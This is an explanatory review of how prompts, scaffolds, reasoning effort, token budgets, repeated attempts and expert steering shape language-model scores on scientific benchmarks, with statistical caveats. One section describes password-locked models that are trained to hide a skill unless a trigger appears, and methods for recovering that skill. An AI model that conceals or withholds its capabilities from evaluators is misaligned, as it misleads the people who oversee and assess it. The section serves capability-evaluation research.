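# How prompting, elicitation and user expertise affect what frontier language models achieve on scientific tasks

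## What is elicitation, and which parts of a result can the user change?

Elicitation is everything people do to get the best performance on a task from a trained language model without changing the model itself, including writing the prompt, providing tools, setting the running time and making repeated attempts. It matters because the same model can get a question wrong under one setup and right under another. For example, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro wrongly said an equation from black hole physics had no interesting symmetries, then found them in a new conversation that began with an easier equation. Either answer alone could have been published as a finding about what the model can do in physics.

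### From prompt to answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and nothing a user types changes them. The function's input is the prompt, which is all the text and files the model receives, split into short pieces called tokens. The function assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

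Chance enters at the draw, and a setting called temperature controls how much of it there is. If the model gives candidate token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T=1$. The likelier token's probability rises to 62% at a temperature of 0.8, and to 88% at 0.2. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in deliberately strange languages, uses both of these settings, 0.2 to keep results nearly repeatable and 0.8 to get eight different attempts at each problem. A model samples thousands of tokens to write a long scientific answer, and each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so a single early difference can make two runs of the same prompt diverge.

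Most current models also write out some working before they answer. This chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, and the final answer depends on it because it has become part of the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and invents a justification. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and answers "coffee bean".

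Reasoning effort is the setting or budget that controls how much of this working a model does. OpenAI's documentation lists levels from "none" to "max", although individual models accept only some of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that lower effort doesn't change a model's core abilities but gives it less time to plan, explore options and reread its own work.

Tools are programs outside the model, such as a Python interpreter, a web search or a proof checker. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and software called a scaffold (often called a "harness") runs the program and pastes the result back into the text. The scaffold may also divide the work, check answers or restart the model when it gets stuck. People who use ChatGPT are therefore using a system that contains both a model and other software.

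### The layers between a model and a reported result

Holtzman and Tan (2025) point out in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that a language model is a probability distribution and yields no answers by itself. It becomes a system that anyone can evaluate only when combined with a prompt and a method of sampling tokens. Scientific work involves more parts than these, and eight of them deserve separate names.

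The first part is the task statement, which gives the question, the material that comes with it, and the criteria for success. The operator, meaning the person at the keyboard, controls it in ordinary use, and the designers control it in a benchmark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, can require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grading program checks one particular location. An agent (a model that a scaffold runs in a loop with tools) can then fail even if its script works. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an incapable model.

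The operator or the evaluator also chooses the wording, which is how an unchanged task is phrased. Evaluators word even simple tests differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. All four use different prompt templates, and only two tell the model to think step by step. Their default temperatures also differ, ranging from 0 to 1.

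Instructions on how to work are separate from the question. They may ask the model to try small cases first or to check every step, and some prompts include worked examples. Both operators and vendors write these instructions. Vendors put theirs in a system prompt, which the product places before the user's text and often hides from the user.

The developer sets the available levels of reasoning effort and the default, and the user can change the level where the product allows. The default is "medium" for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and "high" in the table of levels in Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*. Sometimes the chosen level doesn't reach the model. When Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model through an intermediary, one cloud provider failed to receive the effort level, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Faults of this kind, along with cut-off replies and rate limits, arise between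 the user and the model, and the user can do little about them except switch provider.

In a chat product, the vendor builds the scaffold. Researchers who use the model through a programming interface can build their own and set the maximum number of tokens the model may use. The effect of this limit varies widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised it from one million to ten million tokens on problems from FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average across six models, but the sample was only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, a far larger increase in the limit added about 0.3 points.

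Then there is the number of attempts, which whoever pays for the runs controls. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts ($p = 0.02$), fifty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. This is useful only if a person or program can pick out the good answer. A proof checker can do this quickly, but testing a hypothesis in biology may take months in a laboratory. If a user needs every answer to be right, the relevant quantity is $p^k$, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three trials, it has a 42% chance of succeeding every time and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3).

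The formula holds for a single task, so applying it to a benchmark average can be misleading. A model that scores 50% on single attempts may have an even chance on every question, in which case it will solve nearly all of them within ten attempts. Or it may always solve half the questions and never the other half, in which case ten attempts won't raise its score.

Steering is what the operator does after the first prompt: objections, hints, redirections and requests for repair. A run without steering is a one-shot run. Even minimal steering gives the model information. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Resubmission added 9.3 points over the first submission when the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and 25.2 points when it reported whether each answer was right. An operator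 who knows the solution and keeps typing "no, that's wrong" gives the model the same information, perhaps without thinking of it as help.

The last layer is selection, the choice of which runs, answers and problems to count. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Selection can be disclosed, as in Epoch AI's combined index. Epoch AI states that it uses each model's highest score across effort settings and providers because it wants the upper end of capability, so the index does not represent typical performance.

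In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao objected to treating AI capability as a "singular quantity". That month, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Tao asked what would happen to the human contest if the team leader could change its format. The students might get days instead of hours, or questions rewritten in a more convenient form. They might have computers and textbooks, work on one problem together, and get a hint whenever they went off track. The leader might submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under these. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces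 Tao's argument in full.

Mowshowitz accepts the objections as valid but thinks they matter mainly for comparisons between models of similar strength. He argues that nearly any high school student given almost all of these advantages would still score zero. The pass@k formula supports this in the extreme case, since no number of attempts helps when $p=0$. But for research problems at the edge of a model's ability, $p$ is small but not zero, so Tao's changes of format can determine whether anyone sees a success.

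### Three claims that sound alike

Reports of AI results in science tend to run together three different statements.

"The model can do this" means that there is some setup, within stated resources, in which the model succeeds. One verified success establishes this, provided the prompt did not contain the answer. Failures are evidence only about the setups that somebody tried. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, warns that weak prompting strategies, poorly chosen examples or unsuitable sampling settings can make a model look less able than it is. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given setup and its score under the best setup known at the time.

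"The model does this by default" is a claim about how often the model does something when a user asks a plain question once, at the vendor's standard effort level. Only repeated runs can support the claim, and it can become false when the vendor changes a setting.

When a person gets a model to complete a task, the result depends on both of them. Most of the cases that Bubeck and colleagues report are of this sort. They write that GPT-5 can contribute to research when "guided by an expert", and they concede that results may depend on fine details of the first prompt and the later replies. Such a case is evidence of what the model itself can do only to the extent that a reader can separate out the expert's contribution, which requires a transcript. Benchmark scores have a similar problem with the scaffold, the software used to run the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that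 these scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do.

Suppose a mathematician runs a model fifty times on an open problem, finds one correct proof among the fifty attempts and publishes it. The model can produce a correct proof, although by default it almost certainly doesn't, and the mathematician did part of the work by recognising which attempt was correct.

### Prompting as a source of gains, and as a science

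Prompting's reputation comes from its effects on earlier models. In 2019 researchers got GPT-2 to summarize a text by adding "TL;DR" after it. In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed that a larger model could pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that examples with the reasoning written out raised scores in mathematics, and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect the same year by appending "let's think step by step". Developers have since trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to work this way, so a user who types the phrase today is mostly asking for something the model already does.

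Holtzman and Tan conclude from this record that prompting is a behavioural science of a new and opaque kind of organism, since developers train language models rather than program them line by line. Prompt science, as they define it, varies the input in a structured way to test a claim that could turn out false. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, in which people try phrases until a score goes up, without knowing why, and the trick fails on the next model. They agree with critics that plenty of this goes on. In one of their examples, McCoy and colleagues used prompts alone to find out what a model had learned about shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse on other values.

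Holtzman and Tan reply to the objection that prompts are brittle by arguing that a model with little context infers a great deal from small cues, so its sensitivity is itself something to study. They also point out that worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting carried over to other models, at least among large ones, in response to the worry that findings will not.

Their answer to the charge of "prompt hacking" (trying prompts until the score looks good) is less complete. They say that a better result from a better prompt is a real capability of the system that runs on that prompt. That is true for the questions used to measure it. But someone who tries two hundred prompts on one set of questions and reports the best has partly selected for luck, and the same prompt will probably do worse on new questions. The usual remedies in experimental science are to report how many prompts were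 tried and to test the best one on questions that weren't used to choose it.

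## How is the effect of elicitation measured?

To measure what a prompt, a tool or a longer run adds, someone has to run the same model on the same tasks under at least two setups and compare the scores. Let $S(m,e)$ be the average score that model $m$ would get under setup $e$ if it attempted the tasks a very large number of times. Let $E_t$ be all the setups that people know of at date $t$ and can run within some stated budget. The elicitation gap of setup $e$ is then

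$$G_t(m,e) = \max_{e' \in E_t} S(m,e') - S(m,e)$$

Suppose a model scores 40% when a user pastes in the questions and 55% with the best known setup, a gap of 15 points. If somebody finds a setup next month that gets 70%, the gap becomes 30 points, even though the model hasn't changed. Researchers want to know the gap to the best possible setup, but nobody can list every possible setup, so the gap they measure is only a lower bound.

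METR (2024), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, wrote guidelines for raising this lower bound. Evaluators begin with practice tasks and sort the model's failures. Some are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the agent submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. Evaluators may fix these even in the final test, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept, they may try to fix that only on the practice tasks, and any such error in the final test counts as a failure. Finally, they state that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to raise it. METR hadn't tested the full procedure when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations informed guesses. Outside evaluators also have to rely on the developer for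 some information. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, for instance, relies partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

### Models with a hidden skill

Researchers can know the best possible score if they build an ability into a model and then hide it. They train the model to use the skill only when the prompt contains a password. With the password, the score shows what the model can really do. An elicitation method then has to bring the skill out without the password, and the share it recovers is

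$$r = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}$$

If the locked model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it, and 50% with a prompt instead, the prompt has recovered three quarters of the hidden skill.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning (a little extra training) on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden skill, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower domain. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, also often worked, but less reliably. An ordinary user can't do either in a chat window. *The Elicitation Game* is closer to the user's position because it concentrates on prompting and activation steering, in which researchers alter the model's internal signals while it runs. Both methods brought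 out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions but not on code-writing tasks, especially where the researchers had hidden the skill with a newer method based on "circuit-breaking". Combining techniques seemed to help.

However, all of these models were trained to fail, and *Stress-Testing* acknowledges that naturally occurring failures may be different. When an ordinary model doesn't find a proof, it may have no hidden ability to elicit.

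### Changing one thing at a time

In 2024 METR tried to measure how much further work on GPT-4 could improve its performance. It assembled 195 tasks, from repairing servers to answering hard science questions, and gave each run 500,000 tokens. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release on 30%. That difference comes from post-training, which changes the model itself by teaching it to follow instructions and use tools. METR then kept the June release fixed and improved the scaffold, with better prompts, more tools, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of about 6 points either way, but the increase was not statistically significant.

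METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically better once its developer has trained it competently. The gain it measured could be too high or too low. METR included some groups of tasks only after checking that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one task in the group, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength. But it tried a limited range of techniques, so it may have missed larger gains. The measured gain also depends on the starting agent. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one with the same model, so an evaluator who had started from either would have reported a larger gain for the same final agent.

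*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Each company has tuned its agent's scaffold to its own models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. To compare the scaffolds, METR used the bootstrap, drawing at random with replacement from the real results to make thousands of datasets. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of these datasets, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In case Claude Code had run short of tokens, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

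Other comparisons change several things at once. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Their deliberately plain scaffold scored about 33%, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The difference of about 29 points is an elicitation gap by the formula above. But the best scaffolds typically use more computation and often have knowledge of the benchmark built into their prompts, and the two scores don't show how much each of these contributed.

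Pimpale and colleagues used the split to make two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a public score of 80.8%. For Cybench, a test of computer security, the two forecasts were much closer, at 55% and 66%. They think this is probably because people had put far less effort into eliciting good scores on Cybench. A small measured gap may therefore only mean that few people have worked on elicitation for that test.

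### Changing several things together

A prompt that tells a model to check its arithmetic might add ten points when the model works alone and nothing when it has a Python interpreter. Testing the prompt in only one of these conditions would mislead an experimenter about the other. A factorial design avoids this by running every combination, here all four, so that the analysis can separate the effects of the prompt, the tool, and their interaction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* by Jason Starace used this design to test three scaffolds with each of five models, and found that the effect of a scaffold depended on the model.

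Without such a design, people tend to multiply effects that they measured separately. David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor do this as an illustration in *Frontier Lag*. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark score of 80.8% and downgrade the configuration in nine steps, removing things like reasoning, tools and a good scaffold. Multiplying the fractions of the score kept at each step gives about 0.12, which leaves 9.9%. This shows how small losses compound, since nine steps that each keep 90% leave only 39%. But the 9.9% is a shaky estimate, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, because only three of the nine fractions come from direct comparisons on this benchmark, all three comparisons also switch to an older model, and the multiplication assumes that the factors don't interact.

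The analysis also has to separate real effects from chance, which comes from two places. Suppose a model answers $n$ questions $k$ times each, and $p_i$ is its chance of getting question $i$ right on one attempt. If the questions are a random sample from some larger pool, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nk}$$

The left-hand term is the chance variation from which questions were included in the test, and the right-hand term is the chance variation between individual runs. If a model averages 50% on 100 questions and has an even chance on each, the standard error is 5 points with one run and 1.6 points with ten. If it always solves half the questions and never the other half, the standard error stays at 5 points however many runs there are, because repeat runs add no information.

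The left-hand term matters only if we want to know how the model does on questions of this sort, rather than just on these 100. According to Future Ethics, report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST draws the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". NIST recommends estimating both kinds of variation together with a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression model that Starace also used.

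### Scores at different budgets

A score at a single token limit doesn't show how performance changes with the budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One example is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a zero for every model. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

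An evaluator can draw the whole curve by running each task once with a generous token limit. A run that finished at 300,000 tokens then counts as a success for every budget above that and a failure for every budget below. METR did this in its 2024 study, where the curves had flattened out by 500,000 tokens. The method is sound only if the agents don't know their limit, because an agent that can see it has millions of tokens left may work more slowly than one that is nearly out. The agents in METR's 2024 study didn't know their limit, but those in the 2026 comparison did, which is one reason to prefer rerunning the test with a larger limit, as METR did in that comparison.

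### Twenty equally good prompts

An evaluator can also test many prompts and report the spread of the results, instead of one score from one prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) lists many such prompts for questions about future events. The control prompt asks only for a probability, and the others add something to it, such as step-by-step reasoning, worked examples or high personal stakes. The median score across such a list shows what to expect from a reasonable prompt, and the range shows how much the choice of prompt matters. An evaluator who reports only the best score leaves out both.

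Imagine that someone tries twenty prompts on 100 questions each, and all twenty have the same true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of twenty scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best prompt should therefore score about $50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59\%$. There is even a 44% chance that at least one prompt reaches 60%. The experimenter can now announce a gain of nine points over a typical prompt, and none of it is real. With 200 prompts, the best would score about 64%. More questions help: with 400 per prompt, the best of twenty should come out just under 55%.

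Testing the winning prompt on a second set of questions removes the false gain. Its luck on the first set doesn't affect its luck on the second, so its expected score there is 50%. To report a gain, the experimenter should run the original prompt on the second set too. With 100 new questions, the new score still has a standard error of 5 points, but it is no longer biased. The bias returns if the experimenter adjusts the prompt after seeing the new score and tests it again on the same questions.

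So far every prompt has had its own questions. In practice all twenty usually answer the same ones, and then they share some of their luck, because an easy set raises every score. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. Only the part of the error that they don't share can put one prompt ahead of another, so the expected best score is

$$50 + 1.87 \times 5 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

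This gives 56.6% when $\rho = 0.5$ and 53% when $\rho = 0.9$. If the prompt's wording doesn't affect the model's chance of answering any question correctly, $\rho$ equals $\text{Var}(p_i)$ divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average accuracy. If the model has an even chance on every question, $\rho = 0$, so testing every prompt on the same questions changes nothing and the best prompt still scores 59%. If the model always solves the same half of the questions, $\rho = 1$ and all twenty prompts tie. They may well tie at 56% if the test happens to contain many questions that the model can solve, and only testing on new questions will show this.

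Testing two prompts on the same questions also makes them easier to compare. The standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points with separate questions and 2.2 points with shared ones at $\rho = 0.9$. Starace's bootstrap keeps this advantage by resampling whole questions, so that all three scaffolds are always compared on the same ones.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. It describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. On a small test, this leaves few questions for the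 final score. A fifth of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond is about 40, which gives a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points at 50% accuracy. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Alternatively, somebody else can keep the questions. PYMNTS reports that NIST has started a programme of this type, which tests models on blind data and includes quantum science and genomics among its first subjects.

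The Network refers readers to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, in which AISI describes its own practice, for the details of the split. In its checklist, AISI asks researchers to set a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also keep test material from leaking into development, and they report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. AISI says elicitation is partly a craft, and the checklist also covers finding and fixing glaring failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats some of these entries as norms that will change.

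AISI also uses elicitation to imitate malicious users who differ in how well they write prompts, how much they know about the subject and how much computing they can pay for. A laboratory that can run dozens of agents in parallel has a much larger $E_t$ than someone with a chat subscription, so the same model has a different best score, and therefore a different gap, for each of them.

### Gains expressed as training compute

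A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a biology test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They take a model trained with computation $C$ and measure its score with an improvement, such as a better prompt. Then they estimate $C'$, the training computation that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The ratio $C'/C$ is the compute-equivalent gain.

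One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. Chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no extra training, had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks but used about ten times as much computation per answer.

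These figures were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and they warn against putting much confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on an arithmetic test also doesn't make a calculator worth 20 times the training overall, because more training tends to help with everything, not just arithmetic. AISI's protocol still cites a range of five to twenty times. That range comes from models that had not yet been trained to reason at length before answering, so it is probably a poor guide to how much a prompt adds today.

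The unit has also become harder to use. Pimpale and colleagues note that the training computation of most frontier models is no longer public, so they used release dates in their forecasts instead. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, converts gains into months of progress. It rates systems by a compute multiplier, a related unit that doesn't refer to the computation used to train the model. A scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 think more raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.38, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress, and increased the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the estimate in months is just as uncertain, and the scaffold may have made no difference or even done harm.

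### What evaluation papers report

To estimate an elicitation gap from published work, you need to know which setup produced each score. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They had the full text of 4,766 of these papers. A language model extracted the details, and Gringras and Salahshoor coded a sample by hand to check its work.

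Gringras and Salahshoor's headline figure is the median gap between the best model each paper tested and the best one available at the time of testing. The gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. However, most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that those tests took place 180 days before publication. If the assumed delay is zero, the overall median rises to 14.84, and if it is a year, it falls to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that give a usable date, the median was only 3.52. Academic papers clearly test models that are behind the frontier, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Papers on scientific reasoning were the closest to the frontier, with a median gap of 3.09. The audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions reached them by testing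 older models.

These figures compare different models, so they aren't elicitation gaps as the formula defines them. In the full texts, only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. Prompting strategy was described in 72% of papers, but only 21% of papers on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on, and fewer than 6% of papers on models that can use tools said whether the model had access to them.

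## How much does the wording of a prompt matter on scientific questions?

Suppose a biologist wants a model to find every fly in a video. Replacing "find the flies" with "you are an expert in computer vision, please find the flies" changes only the phrasing. Adding "a detection counts if it lies within three pixels of the fly's centre" changes the specification by defining success. People call both changes prompt engineering, but with capable recent models, rewording usually moves the average score by a point or two at most. Leaving out the specification seems to do more harm, although the evidence for that comes from observation rather than controlled experiments.

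### Formatting, and how evaluators score answers

Concern about phrasing began with older models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the formatting of prompts but not their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models were still sensitive to formatting, and how well a format worked for one model poorly predicted how well it would work for another.

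Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In log-likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the option labels, such as "A" or "(1)", and takes the most likely label as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. If the model would have begun with a sentence instead of a label, these probabilities may have little to do with the answer it would have given. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method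 and half a point with the judge.

However, the average score can stay stable even when rewording the prompt changes which questions a model gets right. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, under all 12 templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for only 52% of the questions. On the rest, whether the model was right depended on the wording, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

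Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School found the same pattern in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". For GPT-4o, the overall results did not differ significantly, but on single questions the gap reached 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Nobody could have predicted which prompt would do better on a given question, so someone with one hard question has a reason to ask it in several ways.

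Removing the instruction that told GPT-4o how to format its answer lowered the share of questions it got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 points, from about 30%. The share it got right in most runs barely changed, so the instruction made the model more consistent without helping it solve more questions.

### Seventeen prompts for a thermodynamics test

In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) wrote an undergraduate thermodynamics test and tried seventeen prompts on its 33 text-only questions. Some prompts gave a bare instruction, and others asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to eliminate wrong options, assigned it an expert role or made an emotional appeal. GPT-4o, the only model in this experiment, answered all 33 questions three times with each prompt. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% across the prompts. The shortest prompts did about as well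 as several elaborate ones, and the prompts that told the model to eliminate wrong options did badly.

The 18-point range amounts to only six questions out of 33. The standard error of each three-run average is about 3 points, and Geißler and colleagues conclude from this that the prompts really differ. But the highest and lowest of seventeen averages would lie about 10 points apart by chance even if all the prompts were equally good. Some of the difference is probably real, but much less than 18 points. The choice of model mattered far more. When 19 models answered the same questions under one plain prompt, scores ran from 20% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88% for DeepSeek-R1.

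Geißler and colleagues also tested damaged versions of the questions, keeping the prompt fixed and running GPT-4o ten times on each version. The model scored 52% on the original questions. Light spelling and punctuation errors made no difference, while heavy ones lowered the score to 41%. Replacing technical terms with loose near-synonyms lowered it by at most 3 points. Muddled sentences did the most harm, reducing the score to 40% in the mild version and 43% in the severe one.

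These edits were meant to preserve the physics, but they didn't always do so. In the published example, "an ideal gas" becomes just "gas" in the mildly muddled version. That is lost information rather than bad style, since the internal energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature and that of a real gas does not. (The version with loose terminology drops the word too, so this can't explain the whole pattern.)

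### "Let's think step by step"

Evaluators usually measure the effect of a chain-of-thought instruction by comparing it with a prompt that asks only for the answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) noticed that many models write out their working anyway, so both prompts often produce reasoning. They therefore built a stricter baseline by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens.

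They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its built-in reasoning switched off, on 398 competition mathematics problems. Asking for steps added 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, and 16.0 points compared with the forced short answer. Asked for the answer alone, the model had still replied at length to 79% of the questions. If a share $w$ of the supposedly direct answers already contains working, then

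$$\text{measured gain} \approx (1-w) \times \text{gain over forced answers}$$

which gives $0.21 \times 16.0 \approx 3.4$ points, close to the 2.7 that they measured.

Writing out its working raises this model's score by about 16 points, but telling it to do so adds only about 3 for a user who would otherwise have asked for a bare answer. The instruction may add nothing for a user who would otherwise not have mentioned working. When Ariel and colleagues gave no such instruction, their 29 smaller open-weight models still answered school arithmetic problems at length almost every time. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that explicit instructions to reason hinder such models.

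A prompt can accidentally stop a model from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved problems, showing only the final answers, before the arithmetic questions, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0% and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. A scientist who pastes in examples of the desired output could easily have the same effect. However, all of these tests were in mathematics, and the study's other benchmarks cover logic, language and general knowledge rather than natural science.

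### Expert roles

Probably the most popular advice for scientific prompts is to give the model an expert role, such as "You are an experienced organic chemist." According to *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026), the fourth Wharton report found no consistent benefit from expert roles across six models on GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Kassis tested expert roles again on a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, using much longer prompts. The company K-Dense publishes 503 professional profiles, typically about 2,500 words long, which describe how a specialist frames problems, picks tools and checks results. Kassis gave the model the matching profile for each of 4,488 questions from nine tests in chemistry, medicine, climate science, laboratory protocols and other subjects.

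Compared with the baseline prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", the profiles changed average accuracy by −0.6 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). A profile from an unrelated profession scored 0.3 points higher than the right one. The one-sentence role alone scored within about 0.1 points of the baseline. The full profiles also made each answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive. Kassis works for K-Dense, so this result runs against the employer's interest.

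The profiles did more harm when the model worked as an agent on 60 bioinformatics problems with real data files. It solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. Much of the gap came from the profile's length, because the scaffold resent the profile at every turn, which used up the token budget. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts hit the token or time limit, compared with 61 without it. Among first-round attempts that finished, the solve rates were almost identical.

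Kassis also found that failed calls can produce a large and completely misleading result. On one test, 27.9% of calls with the short baseline prompt failed because of provider errors, against 1.2% with the profile. An evaluator who counted failed calls as wrong answers would report that the profile adds 17.6 points, and would credit the unrelated profession's profile with the same gain.

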